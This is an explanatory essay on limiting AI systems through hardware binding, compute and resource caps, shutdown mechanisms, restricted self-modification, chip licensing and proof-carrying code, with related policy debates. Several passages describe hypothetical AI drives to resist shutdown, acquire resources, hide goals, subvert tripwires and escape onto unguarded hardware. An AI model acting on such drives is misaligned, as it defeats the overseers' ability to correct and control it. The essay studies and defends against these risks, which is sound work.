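# Limiting AI systems through specified hardware, fixed resources, shutdown mechanisms and restricted self-modification

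## What are the four limits, and why limit an AI system at all?

Capability control means making an AI system safer by limiting what it can do, rather than by shaping its goals. In a 2011 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro listed four such limits for a safe program: it runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, reliably shuts down in specified conditions, and limits its self-improvement to specified types. A fifth rule closes a loophole by requiring any computation the program starts to obey the other four. He called these formal properties, meaning that the program's makers would prove them mathematically from a precise description of the program and the machine it runs on.

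### The limits on a working system

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to fix bugs in its billing program, and runs the agent on machines it rents in a data centre. The agent is built around a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Before the company began using the model, its developer had set the weights through training, in which computers processed a huge amount of text and code and gradually adjusted the weights to improve the model's predictions. The rented machines now run the finished model to produce outputs, which is called inference. Training and inference both take compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers measure in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). The weights are stored in a large file, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Some developers publish this file, and their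 models are called open-weight models.

A language model on its own only produces text. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes how it becomes part of an agent: a person states an objective in ordinary language, the model develops a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the results to the model. The coding agent reads the billing program, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, perhaps for days, without anyone approving each step.

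The hardware limit restricts this agent to the rented machines, to stop a copy of its weights from running on a computer where nobody enforces the other rules. (With an open-weight model, it is too late to keep the weights in one place.) The resource limit caps the processors, memory, hours and money the agent may use, and specifies which network addresses it may access. Without this limit, the agent could rent a thousand more machines to find a fault faster, because the instruction to fix the billing program doesn't exclude that.

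The shutdown limit specifies when the agent stops, such as after an order from the company, at the end of the job, or after an unexpected reading. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, recommended shutdown after an unexpected reading as a general fallback, with the system switching itself off whenever any measurement of its environment leaves a narrow range.

Self-improvement needs particular care in this example because the agent writes software and is itself largely software. Self-modification covers any change a system makes to its own weights, code, memory or goals, as well as building a system to replace itself. The company might let the agent keep notes on the billing program from one day to the next, but forbid it to rewrite the software that runs it or train a successor. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a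 better one with little or no human input. Omohundro defined the limit on self-modification more precisely in his 2013 version of the list, allowing the system to improve itself only in ways that keep the other constraints in force.

A coding agent also routinely starts other programs, which is why the fifth line matters. If the rules applied only to the agent, it could launch a helper with no budget and no off-switch and still comply.

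### Why almost any goal could cause trouble

Omohundro argues for the limits using the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to maximize the total rating of the opponents it beats. The robot will resist being turned off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It will try to get more resources and make copies of itself, because both lead to more and better chess. It will resist being taught to care about checkers, because it would then play less chess. It will also try to improve its algorithms so that it wins more games. All of these behaviors follow from its chess goal, without anyone giving it an instinct for self-protection or a desire for computers.

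Behind the robot stands the standard model of rational choice from economics. An agent has a utility function U, which gives each possible outcome s a number, and a set of beliefs P about which outcomes follow from which actions. It picks the action a with the largest expected utility:

Σ P(s | a) · U(s), summed over all outcomes s.

The following points hold for almost any U. Once the agent is off, it can do nothing more to raise the sum. Extra resources usually raise the best sum it can reach and never lower it, because it can leave them unused. A better algorithm finds higher-scoring actions. A future version of the agent with a different U would choose actions that score worse by the present U. Omohundro presented the conclusions about shutdown, resources and fixed goals as theorems, under the stated assumptions that the mind sits outside its environment, utility depends on that environment,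 actions have real effects and a cost, and self-modification also has a cost.

No real system does the full calculation, because the number of steps grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. In companion slides, Omohundro argued that systems with limited computation still show the same tendencies if someone has shaped them for a purpose. His earlier paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) calls these tendencies drives and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and the four limits are one way to counteract them.

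The main doubt is whether agents will pursue an aim because it is useful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that certain aims would help with a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts for the sake of argument that the aims are useful but denies that this makes agents likely to pursue them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An artificial agent may likewise have several goals that keep one another in check. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the point to self-preservation, which can serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want.

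Thorstad also says that even a general tendency to seek power would not show that AI systems will seek enough of it to disempower humanity. Many people want more money, but hardly any want control of the planet. He thinks the stronger claim needs a separate argument, and he finds the existing ones unconvincing. He grants that training can instil the wrong goal, as when an agent that learned to open chests with keys ended up hoarding keys and ignoring the chests. But he thinks systems that have learned from most of human writing are much less prone to such crude mistakes. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine itself a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because an answer to a hypothetical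 question in a chat may be a poor guide to how an agent with real tools would behave forty hours into a task.

Tarsney takes a middle position. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, with every assignment of values to outcomes as likely as any reshuffling of it, and then asks which options most such agents would prefer. Power is useful to most of them, on several definitions of power. But many options can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. Whether a laboratory gives more power than a newspaper, for example, depends on whether the agent wants to cure a disease or win an election. The theory predicts nothing in those situations. It predicts more about agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which is useful for nearly any goal.

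The argument is therefore little help in predicting the coding agent's everyday behavior, and it has most force for far more capable systems. It still seems to justify precautions. Limits make sense even without the belief that a system will grab resources, because more resources would help it with many of the goals it might have, and nobody can be sure which goals it has. If Thorstad is right, the limits guard against something unlikely, but they would still catch an ordinary bug that starts ten thousand jobs overnight.

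### Limits that take no account of goals

The main attraction of these limits is that engineers can in principle impose them on any system "without regard for its utility function", as Omohundro put it. Thorstad notes that current systems are still hard to interpret despite recent progress, and a system with bad goals might have reason to hide them. A cap on memory works the same way whatever the system's goals are. In his essay *Option control*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if none of an AI's options has a non-trivial probability of leading to a takeover, its motives don't matter for that risk. They still matter for other risks and for whether the AI does useful work. He adds that much of the debate assumes this kind of safety is not realistically available with superintelligent systems.

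Omohundro listed three ways of shaping AI systems and gave each a time frame. Internal constraints, including provable properties and hardware limits, were for immediate use. Choosing good goals was a medium-term project, and using outside forces such as policing and social contracts was a long-term one.

Omohundro did not think the constraints would be enough alone, though. A proof about a program applies only to a model of the program and its hardware, and a system with a motive to break its constraints would look for places where the model and the hardware differ. He cited cryptography research showing that one virtual machine could extract a secret key from another on the same host, although the two were supposedly separate. He also cited Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, who had described a backdoor that appeared nowhere in the source code, so a correct proof about that code would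 have missed it. Physical machines also allow only probabilistic guarantees, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory.

Omohundro therefore advised proving from outside that the constraints hold, and also giving the system goals that leave it no reason to break them. Good goals alone would not be enough, because a system with the goal of obeying a rule might be unable to work out which actions obey it, or might understand the rule differently from its makers. This approach is demanding, since anyone who could reliably give a system the goal of staying within its limits would already have solved much of the problem the limits were meant to get around.

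### Where the limits fall among Bostrom's methods

The term "capability control" comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom calls its counterpart, the shaping of goals, "motivation selection". John Danaher describes four methods of capability control in his summary of the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

Boxing restricts a system's contact with the world, either physically, by confining the machine, or informationally, by limiting what goes in and out. Stunting handicaps the system with slow hardware, little memory or limited data. Tripwires are tests that trigger a shutdown. They may check for escape attempts, abilities that are growing too fast, or suspicious changes in internal processing.

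Incentive methods leave the system able to misbehave but give it reasons not to. In Bostrom's most detailed version, an AI values only secret strings of numbers that its operators hand over one by one. The first string provides 99% of all the utility it could ever have, the second 99% of what remains, and so on. Everything beyond the next string is then worth so little that no long-term plot justifies even a slightly greater risk of losing that string. If misbehaving always carries at least a 2% risk of forfeiting it, and cooperating less than 1%, the AI cooperates. One weakness is that people control the strings, so an AI that came to distrust those people, or to fear that somebody might replace them, could take dangerous precautions.

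Omohundro's four limits only partly match this scheme. Tying a program to particular machines is a kind of physical boxing. A fixed budget is mostly stunting, but partly informational boxing where it covers network access. Shutdown in specified conditions is a tripwire. The limit on self-improvement has no category of its own, though a tripwire for fast-growing abilities is similar. Incentives have no counterpart among the four limits because they work through what the system values.

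Bostrom had doubts about every method. A box with a human attendant is vulnerable because people can be manipulated. Stunting must be severe enough that the system can't overcome it, but not so severe that it leaves an ordinary dumb program. Tripwires may fail because the system subverts them in a way nobody foresaw, or because developers grow impatient when alarms keep halting their project.

A further objection is that limits help only until somebody less careful builds an AI without them. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 13*, compared boxing, stunting and tripwires to slowing down AI research for this reason. She thought this might be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could be nearly as useful as a free one, or could at least help people reach a more stable situation.

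### Building in stages

Omohundro proposed reaching that more stable situation through a series of AI systems, "each limited to be safe, each designs the next". He concluded that people would need AI to design safe AI, because the work is subtle and gets harder as the systems get smarter.

The first generation, S1 in Omohundro's slides, runs on today's standard hardware under the provable limits. People use it to help design a "global immune system" against dangerous AI, a social contract for AI systems, and utility functions that reflect human values. It also helps them design hardware that is easier to reason about, because existing machines were never built for accurate formal modelling. S1 then helps to design S2, which has fewer constraints and stronger guarantees. S2 improves on all these designs and helps to produce S3, with the constraints loosening only as the proofs get better.

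*The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) compares the four limits to the wooden form used to build a stone arch. An arch is unstable until it is finished, so ancient builders laid the stones over a form and then removed it. On this view the limits were always meant to be temporary, which partly answers the complaint that limited systems are less useful.

Omohundro argues that people need not trust S1 to certify S2, because checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard. A proof checker is a short program that people can inspect. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, built a larger programme on this asymmetry, including hardware that would not run any code without a proof of compliance. They argue that a system cannot prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is, so its proofs are useful whatever its goals. Goldhaber and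 Omohundro (2024), in *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, sketched a future in which AI tools replace the world's faulty software and chips with verified ones, and "Provably-Constrained Self-Improvement" replaces unconstrained self-improvement.

The checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem matches what people meant or that the model of the machine is true. A commenter on that post who had worked in cryptography recalled how often researchers there had proved a scheme secure, only for someone to find a mistake in the proof or in the definition of "secure". He expected a proof of safety for an advanced AI to be harder still. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had turned down co-authorship of a paper on the wider approach, offered a bet of up to $10,000, running to the end of 2026, against one of the projects on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list, a mechanical lock with a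 proof that nobody can pick it. Another participant took the bet and later put his chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started in six months.

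## Can an AI system be tied to particular machines?

To tie a model to particular machines, its developer has to make the weights unusable on any others. Encryption and secrets built into chips already do much of this. Making chips run only approved programs is a separate and harder problem, but once the weights are published, it is the only way left to use hardware to restrict where the model runs.

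### Locking the weights to a chip

Suppose the developer of the billing company's agent wants its model to run on 64 rented chips in one data centre and nowhere else. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the world's AI calculation. The binding works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a secret key, K, and sends the data centre only the scrambled file.
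2. Each GPU holds a private key of its own, which the manufacturer put there at the factory, in a part of the chip that ordinary software can't read. The manufacturer also issues a certificate that lets anyone check a signature from that chip.
3. As the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it is loading. A hash is a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the software gives a completely different one.
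4. The developer's key server sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs a message containing that number, its own identity and the hash. This signed message is called an attestation, and the random number stops anyone from reusing an old one.
5. The server checks the signature, looks for the chip on its list of 64, and compares the hash with that of the approved software. If everything matches, it sends K in a form that only this chip can decrypt.
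6. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the model starts.

A thief who copies the file to a 65th machine gets only scrambled data, because the server won't send that chip the key. Tampering with the software on one of the 64 machines changes the hash, so the server won't send the key to that machine either. Tegmark and Omohundro point to existing hardware such as Apple's "secure enclaves", sections of a chip that store keys and handle encryption, and similar technology from Intel.

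Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is secure. If the approved program has a flaw that lets the agent read its own weights and send them out, every attestation will still be valid. Having to trust a small program is an improvement on having to guard a huge file, but someone still has to check that program for flaws.

### Licences that run out

A chip may be moved to another country within days of passing a check. A keep-alive licence deals with this by making permission temporary. The licence is a short signed message that names the chip and gives an expiry date, and the chip stops working unless it keeps receiving new licences.

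Suppose, for illustration, that someone steals a chip on day 10 of its licence. Each licence lasts 30 days, the chip is set to request the next one on day 23, and a three-day grace period follows expiry.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The issuer signs a licence that is valid until day 30. |
| 10 | The thief ships the chip abroad. It works normally there, because the licence is still valid. |
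| 23 | The chip requests a renewal. It fails a location check, so the issuer sends no licence and contacts the registered owner. |
| 30 | The licence expires. The chip slows to a tenth of its speed, which would give an honest owner with a paperwork problem time to save work. |
| 33 | The grace period ends. The chip erases K and runs nothing except the routine that accepts a new licence. |
| 41 | Inspectors find the chip back at its registered address. The issuer signs a new licence, and the developer's server releases K after a new attestation. |

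In this case the thief can use the system for 23 days, but the time could be as short as 10 days or as long as 33, depending on when in the cycle the theft happens. Shorter licences reduce that time, but with a one-day licence and no grace period, a day-long fault at the issuer would also cut off every honest customer.

The useful feature is that the chip stops by default. An order to shut down has to reach the machine, and someone can block it. Blocking a licence only makes the chip stop sooner. (Cutting the power is faster, for anyone who can reach the switch.)

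A chip licensed for a period of time needs a clock that its owner can't turn back. One way to avoid this is to license a set amount of processing instead, after which the chip needs a new licence. The RAND report *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales, Smith and colleagues, 2024) described this as "offline licensing". Such licences could therefore also help to enforce a cap on total compute.

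### Finding out where a chip is

The location check on day 23 could be an inspector's visit, but it could also be a measurement. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the distance d between server and chip therefore satisfies

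d ≤ 300 × t / 2 km.

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 km away. That rules out China's southern coast, which is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore. As long as the chip's private key stays inside it, nothing can make a distant chip look nearby, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is harder to interpret because network congestion can delay replies from nearby chips too.

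Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, already sells something close to this. Its Fleet Intelligence software uses communication delays and server data, and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, the company made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The software verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

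A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. At the hearing recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Senator Tim Scott complained of reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A chip in Malaysia would pass a perfect location check while a developer in Beijing trained a model on it. The Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access in November 2026, and enforcing such a rule requires records of customers as well as chips.

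### Chips that demand a proof

All of these methods depend on a list of approved software that somebody has judged to be safe. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal would replace that judgment with a mathematical proof. Each program would come with a proof that it obeys a written specification, and the chip would check the proof before running the program. A program packaged with such a proof is called proof-carrying code, and a chip that enforces this check is called provably compliant hardware. George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis for much simpler guarantees, such as a program never confusing one type of data with another.

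More exactly, let p be the program, φ the specification and π the proof. The theorem to be proved is

for every input x, running p on x satisfies φ,

and the chip runs p only if a built-in checker accepts π as a proof of it. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but the checker can stay simple. Tegmark and Omohundro cite one for the Metamath proof system that is 300 lines long and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. AI may write the program and the proof, but not the checker, and people keep charge of the specification.

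The proposal covers machines as well as software. "Provable contracts" in secure hardware would control whether a GPU may run a program, a drone may take off, or a DNA synthesizer may make a sequence. "Meta-contracts" would control how those rules could be changed, for example by specifying a voting procedure.

Under this plan, the finished AI systems would mostly be ordinary code rather than neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro consider language models too messy to verify, so they want other AI tools to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* illustrates this with addition, a far simpler task than repairing a billing system. A network learned to add numbers, an automated tool turned what it had learned into a short Python program, and a proof established that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data.

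Some specifications are easy to write, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. For the hardware limit, it would be useful to prove that the chip never runs a program without a valid proof and that its private key never leaves the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that "Don't drive humanity extinct" is much harder to put into symbols.

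Even the easy theorems hold for a physical chip only if it was built as designed, its sensors report accurately, and the model covers any kind of attacker it faces. Tegmark and Omohundro want devices to detect changes in temperature, pressure, electric fields and so on, and to erase their keys when someone tampers with them. They note that a vandal could easily disable such a device by triggering this response. They list formal models of tamper detection, trustworthy sensors and hardware that inspectors can examine as problems that still needed research when they wrote.

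They also argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. But a system with no known safety proof may still be safe, because the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that the axioms leave out.

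### What the critics say, and Omohundro's reply

Critics of this programme start from the difference between proving something about symbols and proving something about the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal tools to check the design of the computer system that guided the landing. They proved that the design would behave correctly for all legal inputs, but not that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail on the way. Historically, about half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

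The next objection is that biological threats are hard to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of what it does in a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need data about the body's starting state, and mapping just a millionth of one human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* said that the biology proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He liked the idea of using AI to write verified software but denied that it could substitute for work on AI safety, partly because people who restricted themselves to verified tools would lose out to those who built general AI.

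Software has a version of the same problem. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database is far harder, because the proof would need a description of every system the program might contact.

Finally, a proof can't show that a particular physical machine is the one it describes. Someone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesizer still has to confirm that the synthesizer on the bench matches it, down to the wiring. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware running it. Critics conclude that such guarantees would need continuous, intrusive inspection, which AI companies would be reluctant to accept.

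Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points but drew a different conclusion. He replied that formal methods are rare today, but that the threats are growing and AI is making proofs easier to produce. He also argued that engineers can design their systems to be easy to verify, so they don't need a method that can decide the correctness of every possible program, which is known to be impossible. On physics, he argued that the known laws already cover everything in ordinary experience, since they hold up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts and chemical bonds involve fewer than 10. Others in the discussion answered that engineers rarely derive anything from those laws. Instead, engineers use approximations fitted to experiments and add a generous safety margin, which doesn't prove that a design is safe.

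Omohundro wanted infrastructure that an AI can't break into, with software free of security holes, sound cryptography, and hardware that doesn't leak its secrets. He gave this as a narrower aim when pressed on whether he hoped to prove that a brain-like system would always act safely. If the hardware were provably protected, people could firmly limit an AI's compute and its ability to copy itself.

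The narrower aim seems much easier to defend, and it is what the hardware limit needs. Showing that a key-release program sends keys only to 64 chips doesn't require simulating a human body, so most of the biological objections don't apply. The objection about matching the proof to the machine applies in full, because a chip that differs from its drawings could fail in ways that no proof about the drawings would reveal. Omohundro also granted that an AI hiding on equipment outside the protected network would be a potentially huge problem. His long-term design requires every AI to run under a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the years before that was in place would be the most dangerous.

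### From 20 person-years to 123 libraries

The cost of proofs has fallen, as expected. The proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls what all the others may do), was finished in 2009. It took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines of proof per line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a verified compiler that translates C code into processor instructions, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines. Few organisations could pay for this much work. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* adds that older programming languages may lack the necessary tools, and that people don't always adopt verified code when it exists.

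In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to change this because a checker rejects their wrong guesses. The company Theorem soon provided evidence with *lf-lean*, in which AI models translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language into another and had to prove each translation correct. The models completed 97% without help. People solved six very hard ones in about two days of work, and the models then completed the rest. Theorem estimated that the whole task would otherwise have taken three person-months. In 2026, Claude wrote a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*).

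In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem applied the method to working software. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse), in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic described the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. One result shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

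The proof covers only particular test programs that use the library, and only when they run one step at a time on inputs below a certain length. It rules out memory errors, which are among the most common ways attackers break in. But a program without memory errors may still compute the wrong answer or release a key to the wrong person. This kind of proof also doesn't cover faults in the processor.

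This is still encouraging for tying a model to machines. The programs that check attestations, release keys and count down licences can be small, perhaps small enough for people to verify even with the effort that proofs used to take. But nobody has a specification for the language model's own conduct, so making proofs easier to produce isn't enough to verify it.

### From reports to legislation

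Governments took up chip controls mainly to enforce export rules, not to contain AI systems. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded these rules. A chip that reports its location, or stops working without a licence, would help against both smuggling and runaway agents.

In early 2024, a report from the think tank RAND examined offline licensing and a "fixed set" design, in which a chip can exchange data at full speed only with a predetermined group of other chips, so that buyers can't combine small purchases into a giant training cluster. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), written around the same time for another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found that many AI chips already had much of the necessary functionality, though it would need strengthening against determined attackers.

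*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) proposed a more general device, known as FlexHEG. A separate "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip and monitors its work, and a tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both. The rules it enforces are software, so the parties to an agreement can update them, and the design is open so that rival governments can inspect it. FlexHEG is still a proposal, but it comes closer than a licence to what Tegmark and Omohundro wanted, because the processor can monitor a chip's work as well as its ownership.

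Congress has pursued a simpler measure, the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. The original version would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips, according to Legis1. A House committee approved a revised version in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

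The revised bill allows up to a year and leaves the method open, so Commerce could choose location pings or just "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a smuggler who knows the date can have the right chips in the room. Like many who expect rapid progress in AI, she also thinks a year is far too long. Negotiators included the act in the annual defence bill text they released on 8 December 2026, according to the Swedish news report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill.

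The dispute has partly been about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia staff had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But two weeks later Nvidia required a large group of customers to use its own location software, which is strong evidence that some form of tracking is feasible.

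### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia says that reporting a chip's location is very different from disabling the chip. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued against kill switches in August 2025 in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as in AI data centres, and he argued that a built-in way to disable them remotely would be a permanent flaw that hackers or hostile governments would look for. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. He also argued that good security has several layers so that no one failure brings down the system, while a kill switch deliberately creates a single point of failure.

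Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government read them using an official store of keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. Reber does not object to optional software for monitoring or remote wiping, as long as the customer knows about it and agrees.

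The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises the same concern about location checks, arguing that any added mechanism gives attackers a new target. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that location pings protect privacy, and that without them the government must choose between blocking legitimate sales and letting chips leak to China.

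The Clipper comparison is only partly fair, because that chip was meant to let officials read private messages. A licence check needs no access to the customer's data, and its design can be public, so "secret backdoor" is the wrong description. Lawmakers could also limit it to data-centre chips and exempt hospital scanners. The point about a single failure is much stronger. If one office issues the licences for most of the world's AI chips, a break-in or botched update there could stop all of those chips within one licence period, whereas a failed location check only raises a false alarm. That is a good reason to treat licensing and location checks separately. The Chip Security Act mainly concerns location, although Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* relayed a report that the original bill left room for kill switches later.

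### Where the ties can fail

Binding a model's weights to particular hardware probably protects better against the AI agent itself than against a rival state. Someone who owns a chip can spend as long as they like in a private laboratory trying to extract the secrets inside it. Tamper-resistant enclosures make this slower and more expensive, but a government may have the equipment and patience to do it anyway. An AI agent trying to copy itself to another computer works through software, so it would need human helpers to open a chip.

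Chips already sold are harder to deal with than the bills suggest. Software such as Fleet Intelligence can run on existing machines, but only while the owner cooperates, and nobody can add a tamper-resistant enclosure to a chip whose location is unknown. Older chips will make up a smaller share of the total over time, which helps somewhat. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, today's chips would make up an eighth of it in three years. But those that hadn't broken could still run any model they can run now.

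Encryption doesn't protect weights that have already leaked in readable form. Tegmark and Omohundro note that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, someone leaked its weights within a week. The remaining option for leaked weights, as for open-weight models, is to control the chips so that powerful hardware anywhere runs only approved programs. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that this requires a global standard covering all providers of such hardware. If one large manufacturer stayed outside the agreement, unapproved models could run on its chips.

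The manufacturer holds the key that certifies chips, the developer holds K, and the issuer holds the key that signs licences. Anyone who steals the issuer's key can license any chip, and whoever controls the issuer can switch off chips belonging to a competitor or another country. Foreign buyers are aware of this risk. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a backdoor, which the company denied (PC Gamer, *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*).

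The signing key could be split among five holders in different countries, with any three needed to sign. A thief would then need three pieces instead of one, and no single government could cut anybody off. But three holders could still stop every chip by refusing to sign. Requiring four signatures would make theft harder, but it would also let just two holders stop every chip.

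## Does capping compute cap what AI can do?

A cap on compute limits what goes into an AI system, in the hope of limiting what the system can do. Compute is easier to restrict than datasets or training methods, which anyone can copy for almost nothing and send abroad in seconds. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them.

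Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

Compute is also easy to count. Ten thousand chips that each do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would do 10²⁶ FLOP in 116 days (about 10⁷ seconds). Real chips run well below their top speed, so the job would take longer. An inspector can still check the total against purchase records and electricity bills without understanding anything about the model.

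### More compute, less error

The other attraction is that more compute has improved language models in a predictable way. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the average over many tokens measures how badly it predicts. When developers divide their compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text, the loss L follows a simple curve:

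L = E + a · C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, a and α are constants, and E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured α at 0.093 for modern language models. With that value, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. An influential 2022 study used different text and got 0.154, which means halving takes about 90 times the compute. With either value, we can calculate how much improvement a developer loses if a cap rules out the next tenfold increase in compute.

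The curve doesn't predict which abilities appear. Loss is an average over recipes, legal contracts, computer code and everything else in the text, so a small drop could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from a new skill at finding security holes. The curve also leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this is where models learn to solve science problems and write code. He still values loss as a research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

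The amount of compute an AI system uses isn't always a good guide to its ability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can, used about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4, according to Aguirre. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, reports that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that Grok 4 lacked the other companies' improvements in method.

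When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. That is reasonable for a database, but a regulator can't use the estimate as an independent sign of the model's ability, because it was derived from measures of that ability.

### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, but he still proposes two hard limits on it as a backstop against superintelligence. The total compute behind any output of an AI model could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and no AI system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Companies would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. He roughly estimates that 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips reach 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so reaching the speed cap would take about 100,000.

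The second cap is there because a model that is safe at human speed might not be safe at a thousand times human speed. Aguirre thinks that unless the two caps were quite low, they would probably still allow general AI powerful enough to disrupt society, so he also wants strict legal liability and licensing.

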